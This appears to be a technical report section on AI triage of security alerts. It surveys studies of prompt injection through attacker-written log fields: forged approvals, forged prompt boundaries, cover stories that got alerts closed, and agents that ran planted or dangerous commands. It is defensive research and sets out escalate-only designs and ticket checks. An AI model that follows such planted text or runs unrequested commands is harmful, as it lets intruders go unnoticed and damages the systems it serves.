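| False positives left per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Attack alerts closed | none | 31 of 59 | 21 of 59 |
| Detected cases lost | none | 17 of 39 | 12 of 39 |
| Attacks still in the queue, of 73 | 39 | 22 | 27 |
| Share of remaining alerts that come from attacks | 57% | 88% | 88% |

Both models removed about 90% of the false positives. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining alerts would be genuine, so an analyst would find the queue much improved, but could not tell from it that the model had closed 12 or 17 attacks.

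The team could have spotted a problem this time from the share of closures that were correct, which was only 56% for flash-lite and 62% for Gemini 4. Both shares were this low because more than half the alerts in this queue came from attacks. If only 1% did, as in the example SOC, the same error rates would put both shares above 99%.

When the models wrongly closed alerts, they had received evidence of an attack and classified it as harmless. Invented evidence was not the cause, since no answer cited an event that was missing from the material the model had received. The errors also did not look random, because a repeat run gave the same verdict on every alert.

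With background details about people and devices, flash-lite left 30% of the attacks in the queue, compared with 21% without them, at the same number of false positives. Letting the models search for more evidence also kept more attacks in the queue, 47% for flash-lite and 41% for Gemini 4, but with 18.7 and 9.3 false positives a day, respectively. In ALERT-BENCH, longer investigations brought no similar improvement, so whether more searching helps seems to depend on the setting.

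Canale's figures also show why alerts and cases need separate counts. One variant sent rare and severe signals straight to analysts, bypassing the model. With Gemini 4, this variant closed 22 attack alerts and lost 9 cases, while the ordinary arrangement closed 21 alerts and lost 12 cases. A team that counted only alerts would have preferred the ordinary arrangement, even though it lost more cases.

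The exact percentages are not very reliable. Losing 12 of 39 cases is compatible with a true rate between about 19% and 46% (95% interval), so the experiment does not establish how much better Gemini 4 is than flash-lite. Canale also simulated about 49 attacks a day on a company of 200 people, far more than any such company would face. The losses were also measured with a model that may close alerts on its own judgment. A complete pipeline in which a fixed policy first decides what the model may close lost far fewer cases.

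### Fixed queries and an "uncertain" verdict

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), of the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, obtained much better results in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. They divided the investigation into stages and restricted what the model could do at each one.

The workflow starts with a fixed overview query, which counts the events and lists the most frequent warnings and network addresses. In the first call, the model picks up to four queries from a prepared menu. It may add one database query of its own and must add a keyword search of the text logs. Ordinary code checks the queries, restricts them to the relevant period and runs them. In the second call, the model summarises the results. In the third, it gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain from the summary alone, and may also request one more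 round of evidence.

Eilertsen and colleagues tested this on two half-hour stretches of logs from one web server. One contained reconnaissance, password guessing and an attempted break-in, and the other was quiet. In both, the workflow responded to an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". Four models investigated each stretch 100 times. For comparison, the same models gave a verdict from the alert and the overview query alone.

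The table treats "benign" as closing the alert and sends everything else to a person.

| Model | Attack runs closed: overview only | Attack runs closed: full workflow | Harmless runs closed: overview only | Harmless runs closed: full workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 0% | 14% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 4% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 3% | 63% | 85% |

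With the full workflow, no model closed more than 4% of the attack runs, and on average the models labelled 93% of them malicious. These results are much better than ALERT-BENCH's 40.4%. Model strength cannot explain the difference, because the results came from small, inexpensive models, including one that Anthropic released in March 2024.

The workflow improved different things for different models. Eilertsen and colleagues write that, with the overview alone, all the models classified the attack as harmless, but their results show this only for Gemma. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5-mini almost always returned "uncertain", which would have sent the alert to a person. The workflow helped Haiku mainly by allowing it to close most harmless runs. GPT-5-mini still closed nothing, so a SOC using it would send every false alarm to an analyst. It did label all the attack runs malicious, which would help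 analysts decide what to read first.

Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* claims that the same model with the same data goes from useless to accurate almost entirely because of the structure around it. The experiment does not support this, because the full workflow also gave the model far more evidence than the overview did. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the fixed stages from that of the extra data. A fairer test would compare the workflow with a model given the same query results without the staged process.

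### Why the results differ so much

The tasks are less alike than they sound. In the Oslo study, the model had to decide whether an attack took place on a given server in a given half hour. Someone had already selected the right server and half hour, so nearly any sensible search would find something. For example, the attack period included 286 failed logins to a single account. In ALERT-BENCH, the model had to choose where and when to look, and then decide whether one particular alert belonged to an attack.

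The Oslo instructions also listed the behaviour the model should look for, including repeated login failures, scanning and attempts to exploit public web applications. This was a strong hint, because the list closely matched what the attack stretch contained. A SOC should write such guidance for attacks it expects, but the test cannot show how the workflow would handle an unexpected attack that the instructions don't describe.

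ALERT-BENCH also forces every investigation to end in escalation or dismissal, so a model with little evidence has to guess. The Oslo study let the model answer "uncertain" and told it to reserve "malicious" and "benign" for cases where it was confident. This probably prevented some wrong closures, but the study did not test the workflow without the "uncertain" option.

The main limitation of the 4% figure is the small amount of data behind it. Running a model 100 times on the same half hour shows only how consistent it is on that half hour, so the runs do not count as 100 separate attacks. Eilertsen and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and acknowledge that a single scenario cannot represent real alerts. Their logs come from an earlier edition of the collection that ALERT-BENCH uses, so the two studies together cover only a small family of recorded attacks.

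A peer-reviewed study provides evidence against relying on a language model at all. In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 178 alerts from a small test network, one at a time and with no surrounding logs. Several of the models recognised most of the attack alerts, but a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, had the best overall score for telling attacks from false alarms. The test network may have made the task easier for the language models, since the alerts contained giveaways such as the domain name "soclab.internal". Systems trained on a SOC's own past decisions also close harmless alerts while missing few attacks, according to *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on triage by several cooperating models. Like the support vector machine,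 these systems need correctly labelled alerts, which many SOCs lack.

Attacks were far more common in all these tests than in the example SOC. They made up 18% of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH, 50% of the runs in the Oslo study, 57% of the alerts in Canale's experiment and 58% in that of Rieger and colleagues. This distorts any figure that mixes attack alerts with other alerts, such as accuracy or the share of correct closures. The share of attack alerts that a model closes is a better basis for an estimate, because a team can multiply it by the number of attack alerts it expects. At the 36% rate Gemini 4 showed in Canale's experiment, a model would close between 3 and 4 of the example SOC's 10 attack alerts a day.

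Even that estimate holds only if the team's attacks resemble the tested ones. All the rates in this section also come from attacks in which nobody wrote text to influence the model.

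## How attackers' text changes a model's verdict

Attackers can raise a model's error rate by writing text for it to read. They need no special access, because they can add the text to the request that carries the attack, and the server logs both. Success depends on how they present the text. In tests from 2026, plain orders to ignore an attack almost never changed a triage verdict, while forged approvals and plausible explanations often did.

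### How a request reaches the prompt

In the web server example, the attacker's user agent passes into a log line and then into an alert. A triage program then puts the alert and the events behind it in the model's prompt, next to the SOC's own instructions. The prompt now contains text the attacker wrote, even though every component worked as designed. Canale's pipeline cut each event's free text to 400 characters, which still leaves room for several sentences.

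An attacker's text can still reach a model when a firewall blocks the request containing it. SC Media reported a demonstration of this by researchers from the company Tenet at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference in Las Vegas in 2026. The attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's web application firewall, a filter in front of a website, will block. Cloudflare logs the blocked request with its user agent, and an AI agent reads that text later when someone asks it to review errors.

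Log software may shorten, re-encode or drop an attacker's text before it reaches the model. Another DEF CON presentation, Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, catalogued the attacker-written fields that survive in a commercial-scale SIEM and tested whether text in each one reached and steered the agents built on it. A team needs the same kind of catalogue for its own pipeline.

The table is a starting point. Its middle column combines fields that three papers treat as attacker-written: Canale's, *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), and *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026).

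| Log source | Text an attacker can choose | Facts another component records |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | Page address, user agent, form contents | Time, sender's network address, error code |
| Sign-in service | Attempted username | Time, network address, second-factor result |
| Domain name lookups | The name looked up | Which computer asked, and when |
| Cloud storage | File names, request parameters, user agent | Account, credential, network address |
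| Employee's computer | A program's path and command line | The file's fingerprint, the account that ran it |
| Emergency access request | The stated reason | Who asked, who approved, and when |

The entries in the right-hand column can be trusted only while the attacker does not control the component that records them. An intruder with administrator rights on a server may be able to forge that server's logs, so fewer entries remain trustworthy as an attack progresses.

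Decoys can give attackers another way to put text in front of a model. Some teams leave bait files in cloud storage and treat any access as suspicious, because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them. Manivannan and Alharthi point out that if a decoy accepts uploads, an intruder can also choose file names that will be read by any model investigating the access.

### Orders, forgeries and cover stories

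A direct instruction, such as an order to label the event harmless, works only if the model follows instructions in a log field. Attackers sometimes encode the instruction to get it past keyword filters.

Attackers can use forgeries to hide where their text came from. One kind is a false claim of authority, such as a note that appears to come from a SOC administrator who has already approved the event. Another is forged structure, which imitates the layout of the prompt, for instance with a marker that appears to end the log data, followed by what looks like a finished verdict. Either can work on a model that would refuse an order from a stranger, because the text doesn't appear to come from one.

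A cover story offers an innocent explanation for suspicious activity without telling the model which verdict to return, so the model has to infer one. If it returns a benign verdict based on the story, it is still following its instructions, because triage includes weighing innocent explanations.

The categories overlap, because a forged approval also contains a claim of fact. One way to separate them is to ask how useful the text would be if the model knew who wrote it. An order or a forged approval would be worthless, or even a sign of an attack, but a cover story might still be true, because honest employees also write explanations in command lines and access requests.

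### Forgeries against one small model

Pandey and Bhujang tested orders and forgeries on gpt-4o-mini, an older, small OpenAI model. They generated artificial logs of six kinds of malicious activity, including password guessing and SQL injection (attempts to slip database commands into a web request). They added one piece of text to each log, in a randomly chosen attacker-written field. The model then classified the log, summarised it or recommended a response. They tested each combination of task, defence and kind of text on 120 malicious logs.

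The experiment compared four arrangements. The first had no defence. The second put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The other two kept the tags and added either a keyword filter on the input or a fixed set of permitted outputs.

| Task and kind of text | No defence | Fields marked as data | Marked and filtered | Marked, with fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
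| Classify, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommend, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The planted text succeeded in classification if the model labelled a malicious log benign. In summarisation, it succeeded if the model followed that text, left the attack out of the summary, or concluded that the activity was harmless when the log showed otherwise. In the last task, it succeeded if the model recommended no action or advised against escalating.

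Direct instructions never changed a classification under any defence, but they affected up to 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. Instructions disguised as encoded data failed in every test.

The experiment had no condition without added text, but the failed direct instructions partly make up for this. The model labelled none of the logs containing a direct instruction benign, so it could evidently recognise the attacks themselves. The 68% rate for false authority is therefore probably due to the forged approval, not to attacks that were hard to spot. However, an obvious order may have made a log look more suspicious, so the rate without added text could be slightly above zero.

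The summary results are the most worrying for a SOC that lets models write summaries but not close alerts. With no defence, forged structure corrupted 96% of the summaries, and none carried an explicit "benign" label. Instead, the model omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. In one case, it described a log containing an obvious SQL injection attempt as routine application traffic. A monitor that counted benign labels would have missed nearly all of these failures, and an analyst who read only the summary might have closed the alert.

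The authors report that the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed outputs, the strongest arrangement. Both averages include the encoded instructions, which never worked. For the two kinds of forgery alone, the average fell from about 50% to about 24%.

The individual percentages have a margin of error of about seven to nine points, and they describe one model reading artificial logs. Pandey and Bhujang also show that such findings go out of date quickly. They built a simple simulated analyst from earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that direct instructions would suppress 92% of malicious logs, but they measured 0%. Their own figures may apply just as poorly to current models.

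### Evidence from other models and tasks

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, measured much higher success rates. Their LogInject benchmark has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contain planted text. Across three language models in production use, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most. The average includes attacks meant to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information and take over the output. Only hiding activity resembles getting an alert wrongly closed, so 83.4% is not an estimate of what share of alerts an attacker could close.

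Attackers can also split planted text across several log entries so that no single entry contains the whole message. This succeeded 76.4% of the time in testing. It defeats filters that inspect one entry at a time, because a model that reads many entries together can reassemble the message.

Models differ widely in how they respond to planted text. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) found this with cloud debugging agents, which read error logs and can run commands to fix faults. Shah planted 32 malicious repair instructions in realistic cloud logs and tested each one five times on eight models. The test program intercepted the commands, so none took effect.

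| Model | Runs in which it issued the planted command |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% |

Telling the agents to report findings without running any fixes cut the rate at which most models issued the planted command to zero or nearly zero, but Llama still issued it in 30.0% of runs. These agents had a stronger reason to comply than a triage model would, because their job was to find and carry out repairs. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often planted text would lead a triage model to close an alert. The differences between models show that one model's result is a poor predictor of another's.

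The most effective attack texts looked like ordinary operations documents. GPT-4o resisted one openly labelled override in all five runs but followed a command attributed to an invented company procedure in all five. Devstral's output justified running a planted command on the grounds that the solution was documented in the logs.

Flagging an injection did not guarantee a safe response. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 72% of runs and never issued the planted command, but in 19% it ran a dangerous command of its own. It ran no dangerous commands on harmless logs, so the planted text probably contributed. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged the planted text in 80% of runs but still issued the planted command in 8.8%.

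IT operations agents, which diagnose and repair faults in computer systems, have a similar weakness. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues describe an attack that sends requests that leave misleading records. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that these records led agents to compromise their own systems. According to CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), the attack needs no prior knowledge of the target and got past some tools meant to protect prompts.

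For *The Weight of Evidence*, a DEF CON 34 poster, Wilson built a representative triage agent and altered one piece of evidence in each trial. One attacker-written field was enough to change a verdict. The agent's reasoning stayed coherent when this happened, so a reviewer could not have found the error by looking for a confused explanation. The abstract gives no success rate, but it supports the recommendation to monitor wrongly closed alerts before wrongly escalated ones.

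### An attacker who retries

Most of these tests used fixed text written in advance. Canale tested both fixed text and an attacker who adapts, and the results differed greatly.

In the fixed test, he ran the same simulated attacks with and without instruction-like text. When every attacker-written field contained such text, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed one attack because of it and kept open three it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none because of the text and was more likely to call the altered attacks malicious. On this evidence, a crude instruction is about as likely to hurt the attacker as to help.

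For the adaptive test, a second model played the attacker. It proposed text for fields that an attacker legitimately controls, such as a program's path, a command line or the reason given for emergency access. After each attempt, it saw only the triage model's verdict and then tried again. An attempt succeeded if the triage model closed the alert for the attack.

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
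|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed with no added text | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining attacks, which the attacker then targeted | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Closed within four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Closed within eight attempts | 56% | Not tested |

All the successful texts were cover stories about authorised debugging, routine health checks or scheduled maintenance, and none gave the model an order. The triage prompt already included an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data, but this did not help because the model could follow it and still accept the explanation.

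The percentages exclude attacks that the models closed without a cover story. With those included, flash-lite closed 34 of 46 attacks (about 74%) within eight attempts, and Gemini 4 closed 8 of 28 (29%) within four. For both models, ordinary misjudgement accounted for at least half of these closures, so a model that resisted every cover story would still miss some attacks.

Gemini 4's 17% comes from 4 successes in 24 attacks, so the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 37%. Some of those successes may also be due to chance, because about 10% of verdicts in the fixed test changed for reasons unrelated to the planted text.

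A real attacker seldom sees the verdict on an alert. They might infer it from whether the SOC disables their account, but that is slow and ambiguous. They could instead practise on a publicly available model and reuse the text that works. Canale tested this by replaying text written against the two Gemini models on a small model he had trained for triage. The small model closed 5 of the 34 attacks without added text, and 11 when the attacker could choose the best of the borrowed texts. Practising on a different model therefore helps the attacker, though less than direct feedback does.

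Retrying in a live system also risks detection. The triage model called the activity malicious in most attempts, 85% for flash-lite and 81% for Gemini 4, so a SOC that links alerts about the same account could notice a series of rejected stories. An attacker who has already practised elsewhere may need only one attempt and would leave no such series.

A simple rule in the policy layer, outside the model, allowed an alert to be closed only if the model's stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. With this rule, the attacker's success fell to 30% within eight attempts for flash-lite and 8% within four for Gemini 4. The same attacker did even worse against a complete pipeline, where a fixed policy sent most detected attacks straight to analysts.

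### What each defence stops

Marking fields as data works best against false authority, which is text that claims to speak for the SOC. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, it cut the success rate of false authority in classification from 68% to 15%. It had no effect on forged structure in classification, and in summaries it only lowered the success rate of forged structure from 96% to 75%.

Escaping the field, a standard software technique, can fix part of that weakness. Code replaces characters that have a special role in the prompt's layout, so the program no longer reads a forged end marker as the end of the field. A language model may still respond to text that merely resembles a boundary. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend escaping together with a length limit and a rule that the code linking related events must never use the raw text, but they had not yet built these protections into their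 prototype.

Keyword filters can remove known phrases before the model reads them. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, filtering cut forged structure in summaries from 75% to 27%, but it gave no clear benefit against false authority in classification. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 1 of the 32 instructions planted in Shah's logs, and Google's Model Armor caught none. Both detected the same instructions when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log. The timestamps and error messages apparently made the instructions look normal.

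Removing attacker-written text altogether is more reliable where the task allows it. Pasquini and colleagues built a sanitiser that cleans records according to their structure, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that it blocked their attacks without harming normal performance. IT operations agents can often work without the exact words a visitor typed, but a triage model frequently needs them, because in an SQL injection attempt the visitor's text is the evidence. A designer can still drop fields that an alert does not need, or replace others with facts that code computes, such as whether the company has seen this user agent before.

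Fixed outputs restrict the form of a model's answer, but the model can still label an attack "benign". They prevent a planted sentence from appearing word for word in a ticket, and they cut forged structure in summaries from 75% to 38%. In classification, however, false authority succeeded more often with fixed outputs (33%) than with marked fields alone (15%). Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the restricted choice tipped doubtful cases towards "benign", although "suspicious" was also a permitted label.

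Karanjai and colleagues report that combining filtering, stricter instructions and checks on the output reduced attacks by 90.4%, with 8.4% still succeeding.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail proxy, a program that sits between the triage software and the model. The proxy uses a separate model call to decide whether incoming text contains an injection, and blocks the text if it does. Otherwise it passes the text to the main model, then makes another call to check the answer for personal data and details of the company's systems. The tests used a 14-billion-parameter model running on a single desktop-class machine.

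When asked directly, the bare model recognised 50 of 200 malicious texts, a recall of 25.0%. With the proxy, recall rose to 94.5%, and only one of 1,000 harmless log lines raised a false alarm. The median time per call rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, which is far too slow for checking a password at sign-in but acceptable for triage. Processing the example SOC's 1,000 daily alerts one after another would take about four hours.

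One attempt to make the proxy faster used a much smaller model to decide which texts needed the full check. The median time fell to 0.18 seconds, but recall fell to 58.0%. A set of simple text rules did better at the narrower job of catching texts disguised with tricks such as invisible characters and look-alike letters. The rules undid these tricks and caught all 50 disguised texts without a false alarm or a model call.

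Koutidis and colleagues took the 200 texts from public collections of prompts that try to make chat assistants produce harmful content, and placed them inside log entries. Few attackers who want an alert closed would write anything similar, so the 94.5% does not measure protection against wrong verdicts. The proxy also checks each request separately, so a message split across requests might get through.

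Blocking can also help an attacker. If the proxy refuses an alert, the triage model never sees it, so an attacker could include an obvious injection on purpose to hide the alert from the model. The policy layer should therefore treat a refusal as a reason to escalate. Text addressed to a triage model is also good evidence of an attack by itself.

None of these defences determines whether a cover story is true. The proxy's classifier, for example, has instructions to pass logs that describe a security event and block logs that contain orders. A false account of a maintenance job describes an event, so even a classifier that worked perfectly would let it through. A stricter filter would also have to reject the genuine explanations that engineers write every day, because the words can be identical and the log entry doesn't show whether the maintenance was actually due.

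Asking the model to justify its verdict helps only a little. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that it cite the fields behind any benign judgement, so that the policy layer can reject a closure that cites only attacker-written fields. But the cited fields may not be the ones that influenced the model, and a manipulated model could cite a trustworthy timestamp alongside a false story.

### Checking a claimed change ticket

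Ordinary code can usually check a claim about the company's own affairs against a record. Suppose the EDR software on the payroll server raises an alert at 02:10 on a Tuesday. A web engineer's account has attached a debugger, a tool that can read another program's memory, to the payroll program. The command line contains a change ticket number and a note that the session is approved maintenance.

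The policy layer does not use the description. It has read-only access to the company's change system, which it searches for approved changes that cover this server at this time. The server, time and account used in the search all come from the EDR record, so the attacker's text does not affect it. The search returns one ticket, whose number matches the one in the command line.

| What to compare | Approved ticket | Alert | Match |
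|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Payroll server | Payroll server | Yes |
| Time | Tuesday, 01:00 to 03:00 | Tuesday, 02:10 | Yes |
| Account | Database administrator | Web engineer | No |
| Permitted programs | Database installer | Debugger | No |

The ticket is genuine, but it wasn't issued for the intruder's activity. Checking only that the ticket existed would have made the intruder's explanation seem true. Here the alert stays open, and the policy layer adds the two mismatches to the analyst's note. It should also confirm that someone other than the requester approved the ticket before the work began.

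The last row works only if tickets list permitted programs in a fixed format. Many companies describe the work in a paragraph, which code cannot easily compare with a command line. A model could compare them, but it would again be judging the attacker's text. Until tickets list programs in a fixed format, it is safer to leave that row unconfirmed and keep the alert open.

The same method works for other stories. If someone claims an emergency, code can look for an open incident and check who was on call. If a program has the name of a standard health check, code can compare the file's fingerprint with the company's list of approved software. For a scan by a hired testing firm, the contract should list the network addresses the firm will use.

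Code should check cover stories against records such as change tickets, because a model given those records may still accept a false story. In Canale's experiment, cover stories succeeded even though the models had background on each person. That background did not include change tickets, so the experiment does not show how many stories a ticket check would have stopped.

### When the check fails

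The check is only as trustworthy as the record. If the intruder has stolen an account that can create and approve tickets, they can write the confirmation themselves. Requiring a second approver makes this harder, but not if the intruder holds both accounts or the approver approves requests without reading them. In one of Canale's simulated attacks, a second person approves the request within seconds, a pattern that merits its own alert.

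A record can also be accurate while the activity is malicious. The intruder could take over the database administrator's account, wait for the maintenance window and run the approved installer with a malicious file, and every row of the table would still match. The ticket shows that somebody had permission to do certain work at that time, but not that this person was the one at the keyboard. Catching this intruder requires evidence about what happened next, such as payroll data leaving the company.

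Broad tickets cause a similar problem without any theft. A ticket that permits all maintenance on all servers for a weekend will match almost anything. The policy layer can limit how many servers and hours a ticket may cover and still count as confirmation.

The alert's facts may be false, too. An intruder who controls the payroll server may be able to make its software report the administrator's account instead of the engineer's. A second source, such as the identity system's record of who signed in, makes the forgery harder.

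Finally, the policy layer may find no ticket for legitimate work. An engineer who repairs a fault at night may not write the ticket until morning, or the change system may be offline when the policy layer queries it. In both cases the alert stays open and an analyst has to review it. While these unnecessary reviews are few, they do less harm than closing an alert about a real attack, but an attacker can try to increase their number by flooding the queue.

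## Letting the model escalate alerts but not close them

A model with escalate-only authority can raise an alert's priority but can't lower it or close the alert. A security operations center can enforce this by ignoring every model output that would lower the priority, which stops an attacker's text from closing the alert. An attacker's false explanation may still stop the model from raising an alert's priority, but the alert keeps the priority it would have had without the model. The protection this gives in practice depends largely on how many alerts analysts can read.

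### The maximum rule

Let x stand for everything in an alert, including any text the attacker wrote. Let R(x) be the priority that the existing detection rules assign and M(x) the priority that the model proposes, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The policy layer uses the larger of the two as the final priority F:

F(x) = max(R(x), M(x))

Suppose the rules give an alert on the payroll server a priority of 70, but a story about maintenance leads the model to propose 10. The final priority is still 70. If the rules give an odd sign-in 20 and the model proposes 85, the final priority is 85.

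The larger of two numbers is never smaller than either, so F(x) ≥ R(x) whatever x contains. Suppose analysts read every alert with a priority of at least t. Any alert they would have read without the model has R(x) ≥ t, so it also has F(x) ≥ t and they still read it. The attack alerts they miss with the model are therefore a subset of those they would have missed without it. The same holds for attack cases if analysts find a case by reading at least one of its alerts.

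The proof holds for any model, even one that is badly trained, offline or entirely under the attacker's control. The policy layer only has to treat a missing or malformed answer as 0 and reject any number above 100, because such a number would put an alert ahead of everything else.

The guarantee is relative to the rules. If they give an attack a priority of 20 and a cover story convinces the model, analysts miss that attack just as they would have before. The guarantee also rests on three premises:

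- The rules do not depend on the model.
- Analysts still read every alert that the rules escalate.
- The model's summary does not mislead them about an alert they would otherwise have judged correctly.

### The same idea in malware detection

Malware researchers have worked on a similar problem, in which an attacker adds harmless-looking content to a malicious program until it outweighs the evidence of malice. A monotonic classifier prevents this. If every feature of program x' is at least as large as the same feature of program x, the malware score f is guaranteed to satisfy f(x) ≤ f(x'). *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) explains that, with carefully chosen features, content injected into a malicious file can then only make it look more malicious.

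Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, also use a maximum to build such a classifier. They treat a program as a set of features, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it imports, and their detector takes maximums over that set. These maximums cannot fall when an attacker adds a feature, and the final stage never turns a larger input into a lower score. Adding features therefore cannot lower the program's score, even if the attacker knows the whole design.

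Herzog and colleagues note that monotonic detectors often lose a lot of accuracy on ordinary files because benign features cannot count as evidence. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that an earlier monotonic classifier by Incer and colleagues lost 13% of its temporal detection rate, a measure of how well it detects malware over time. Escalate-only triage has the same drawback. A genuine maintenance ticket cannot lower an alert's priority, so an analyst still has to read the alert.

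The analogy is limited because the maximum rule is monotonic in the model's proposal but not in the attacker's text, so adding a cover story can still lower M. Making the model itself monotonic would be hard. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) identifies two routes to a robust classifier. The first uses features that an attacker can only increase, but an attacker writing a command line can replace words as easily as add them. The second uses only features that are hard for the attacker to change. This suits the rules in a SOC, which can base R on facts that other components record, such as the account and the network address.

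### Keeping the rules independent of the model

The first premise fails if the model's output affects R. Datadog's *Bits Security Analyst* documentation describes one way this can happen. The agent investigates alerts, marks each as benign or suspicious, and can suggest suppressing the detection rule for events with certain attributes. A user can add the suppression from the same panel. A person makes that decision, but on evidence the model selected. Matching events then raise no alert, so the maximum rule cannot apply to them.

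Automatic tuning can have this effect without any manual action. In Canale's simulation, the tuning process identified which rules fired on which people and machines during benign activity, then suppressed those combinations. If a real SOC uses the model's verdicts to decide what was benign, the model sets R.

Past outcomes do less harm when used as input to the model. Elastic reports that correct AI verdicts in its own SOC rose from 60% to 92% after it gave its agents more context, including the reasons cases from the same detection rule had been closed over the previous 30 days. Under the maximum rule, a wrong reason can affect only M.

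In *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026), a rule engine sets each event's severity and playbook before the language model runs. The model may explain these values but cannot change them. This is stricter than the maximum rule and gives up its main benefit, because the model cannot escalate an attack that the rule engine has put on the watchlist for low-risk events.

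Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* describes playbooks that wait for an AI agent and then branch on its verdict. If the agent cannot process an alert, the customer can have the playbook skip that step or stop. Stopping would cancel any later step that notifies an analyst, so a rule-based escalation should come before the agent's step.

A reviewer can test the premise by replaying a month of logs with the model switched off and any exceptions it suggested removed. If an alert gets a higher R in the replay than it did in production, the model's judgement has affected the rules.

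### What analysts see

Under the maximum rule, an alert reaches an analyst, who may still dismiss it because of what the model wrote. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, forged text corrupted up to 96% of the summaries. Datadog displays its agent's verdict in the severity column of the alert list and adds the conclusion to notifications in Slack or Jira. The label leaves the alert open, but an analyst with 200 alerts to read may skip the ones marked benign, which would in effect close them.

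A strict design prevents the model from persuading analysts to dismiss alerts that the rules escalated. On those alerts, analysts see the rule's name and the original records. The policy layer shows the model's note only on alerts that the model raised. Nobody would have read those alerts without the model, so a misleading note on one of them leaves the SOC no worse off.

The drawback is that analysts lose the model's summaries on the alerts they read most, although code can still collect the records for them. If a SOC shows summaries everywhere, Pandey and Bhujang recommend keeping the origin of each field visible in the interface and requiring human review before anyone suppresses an escalation.

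### When raised alerts displace others

The second premise fails most easily. The maximum rule never lowers an alert's priority, but the alert can still drop in the queue when other alerts move ahead of it.

In the example SOC, analysts read the first 200 alerts, which include 6 from attacks. The other 800 include 4 from attacks. Suppose a model reads these 800 and escalates 10% of the harmless alerts and 70% of the attack alerts. That is about 80 harmless alerts and, on average, 2.8 attack alerts, or about 83 in all. If the escalated alerts go to the front of the queue and analysts still read 200 a day, the last 83 of the original 200 go unread.

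Whether this helps on average depends on whether the raised alerts or the displaced ones contain more attacks. About 3.4% of the raised alerts come from attacks. If the original 6 attack alerts were spread evenly over the first 200 places, 3% of the displaced alerts would also come from attacks, and the exchange would gain almost nothing. A good ranking puts attacks near the top, so the last 83 places might contain only one attack alert, and the exchange would gain 1.8 attack alerts. Either way, the guarantee no longer holds, because the team misses some attacks it would have found without the model.

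A SOC has several ways to limit the damage. The table assumes the even spread, which is somewhat pessimistic about displacement.

| Arrangement | Alerts read per day | Attack alerts read, of 10 | Attack alerts newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 | 6.0 | none |
| Raised alerts go first | 200 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 20 places reserved for raised alerts | 200 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| Separate queue, read only after the main one | 200 or more | 6.0 to 8.8 | none |
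| Extra staff read all raised alerts | 283 | 8.8 | none |

Reserved places keep the guarantee for the first 180 alerts and put only the last 20 at risk. The gain is small because 20 escalated alerts picked at random contain 0.7 attack alerts on average. The gain would be larger if the model could rank its escalations well.

A separate queue fully preserves the guarantee if analysts always finish the main queue first. In the example they have no time left afterwards, so the second queue would help only on quiet days. A SOC that uses a second queue should report how many raised alerts nobody opened. Otherwise managers may assume the team has looked at everything the model flagged.

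With extra staff, the team gets the full benefit. CrowdStrike (2025), a security vendor, assumes five minutes for a first look at an alert when it calculates the time its triage product saves. At that rate, 83 more alerts take about seven hours, or one analyst's working day. Full investigations would take far longer. Alternatively, the existing team could read all 283 alerts if each first look took 29% less time, perhaps because software had already collected the records. But if analysts save that time by reading the model's summary instead of the records, the third premise may not hold.

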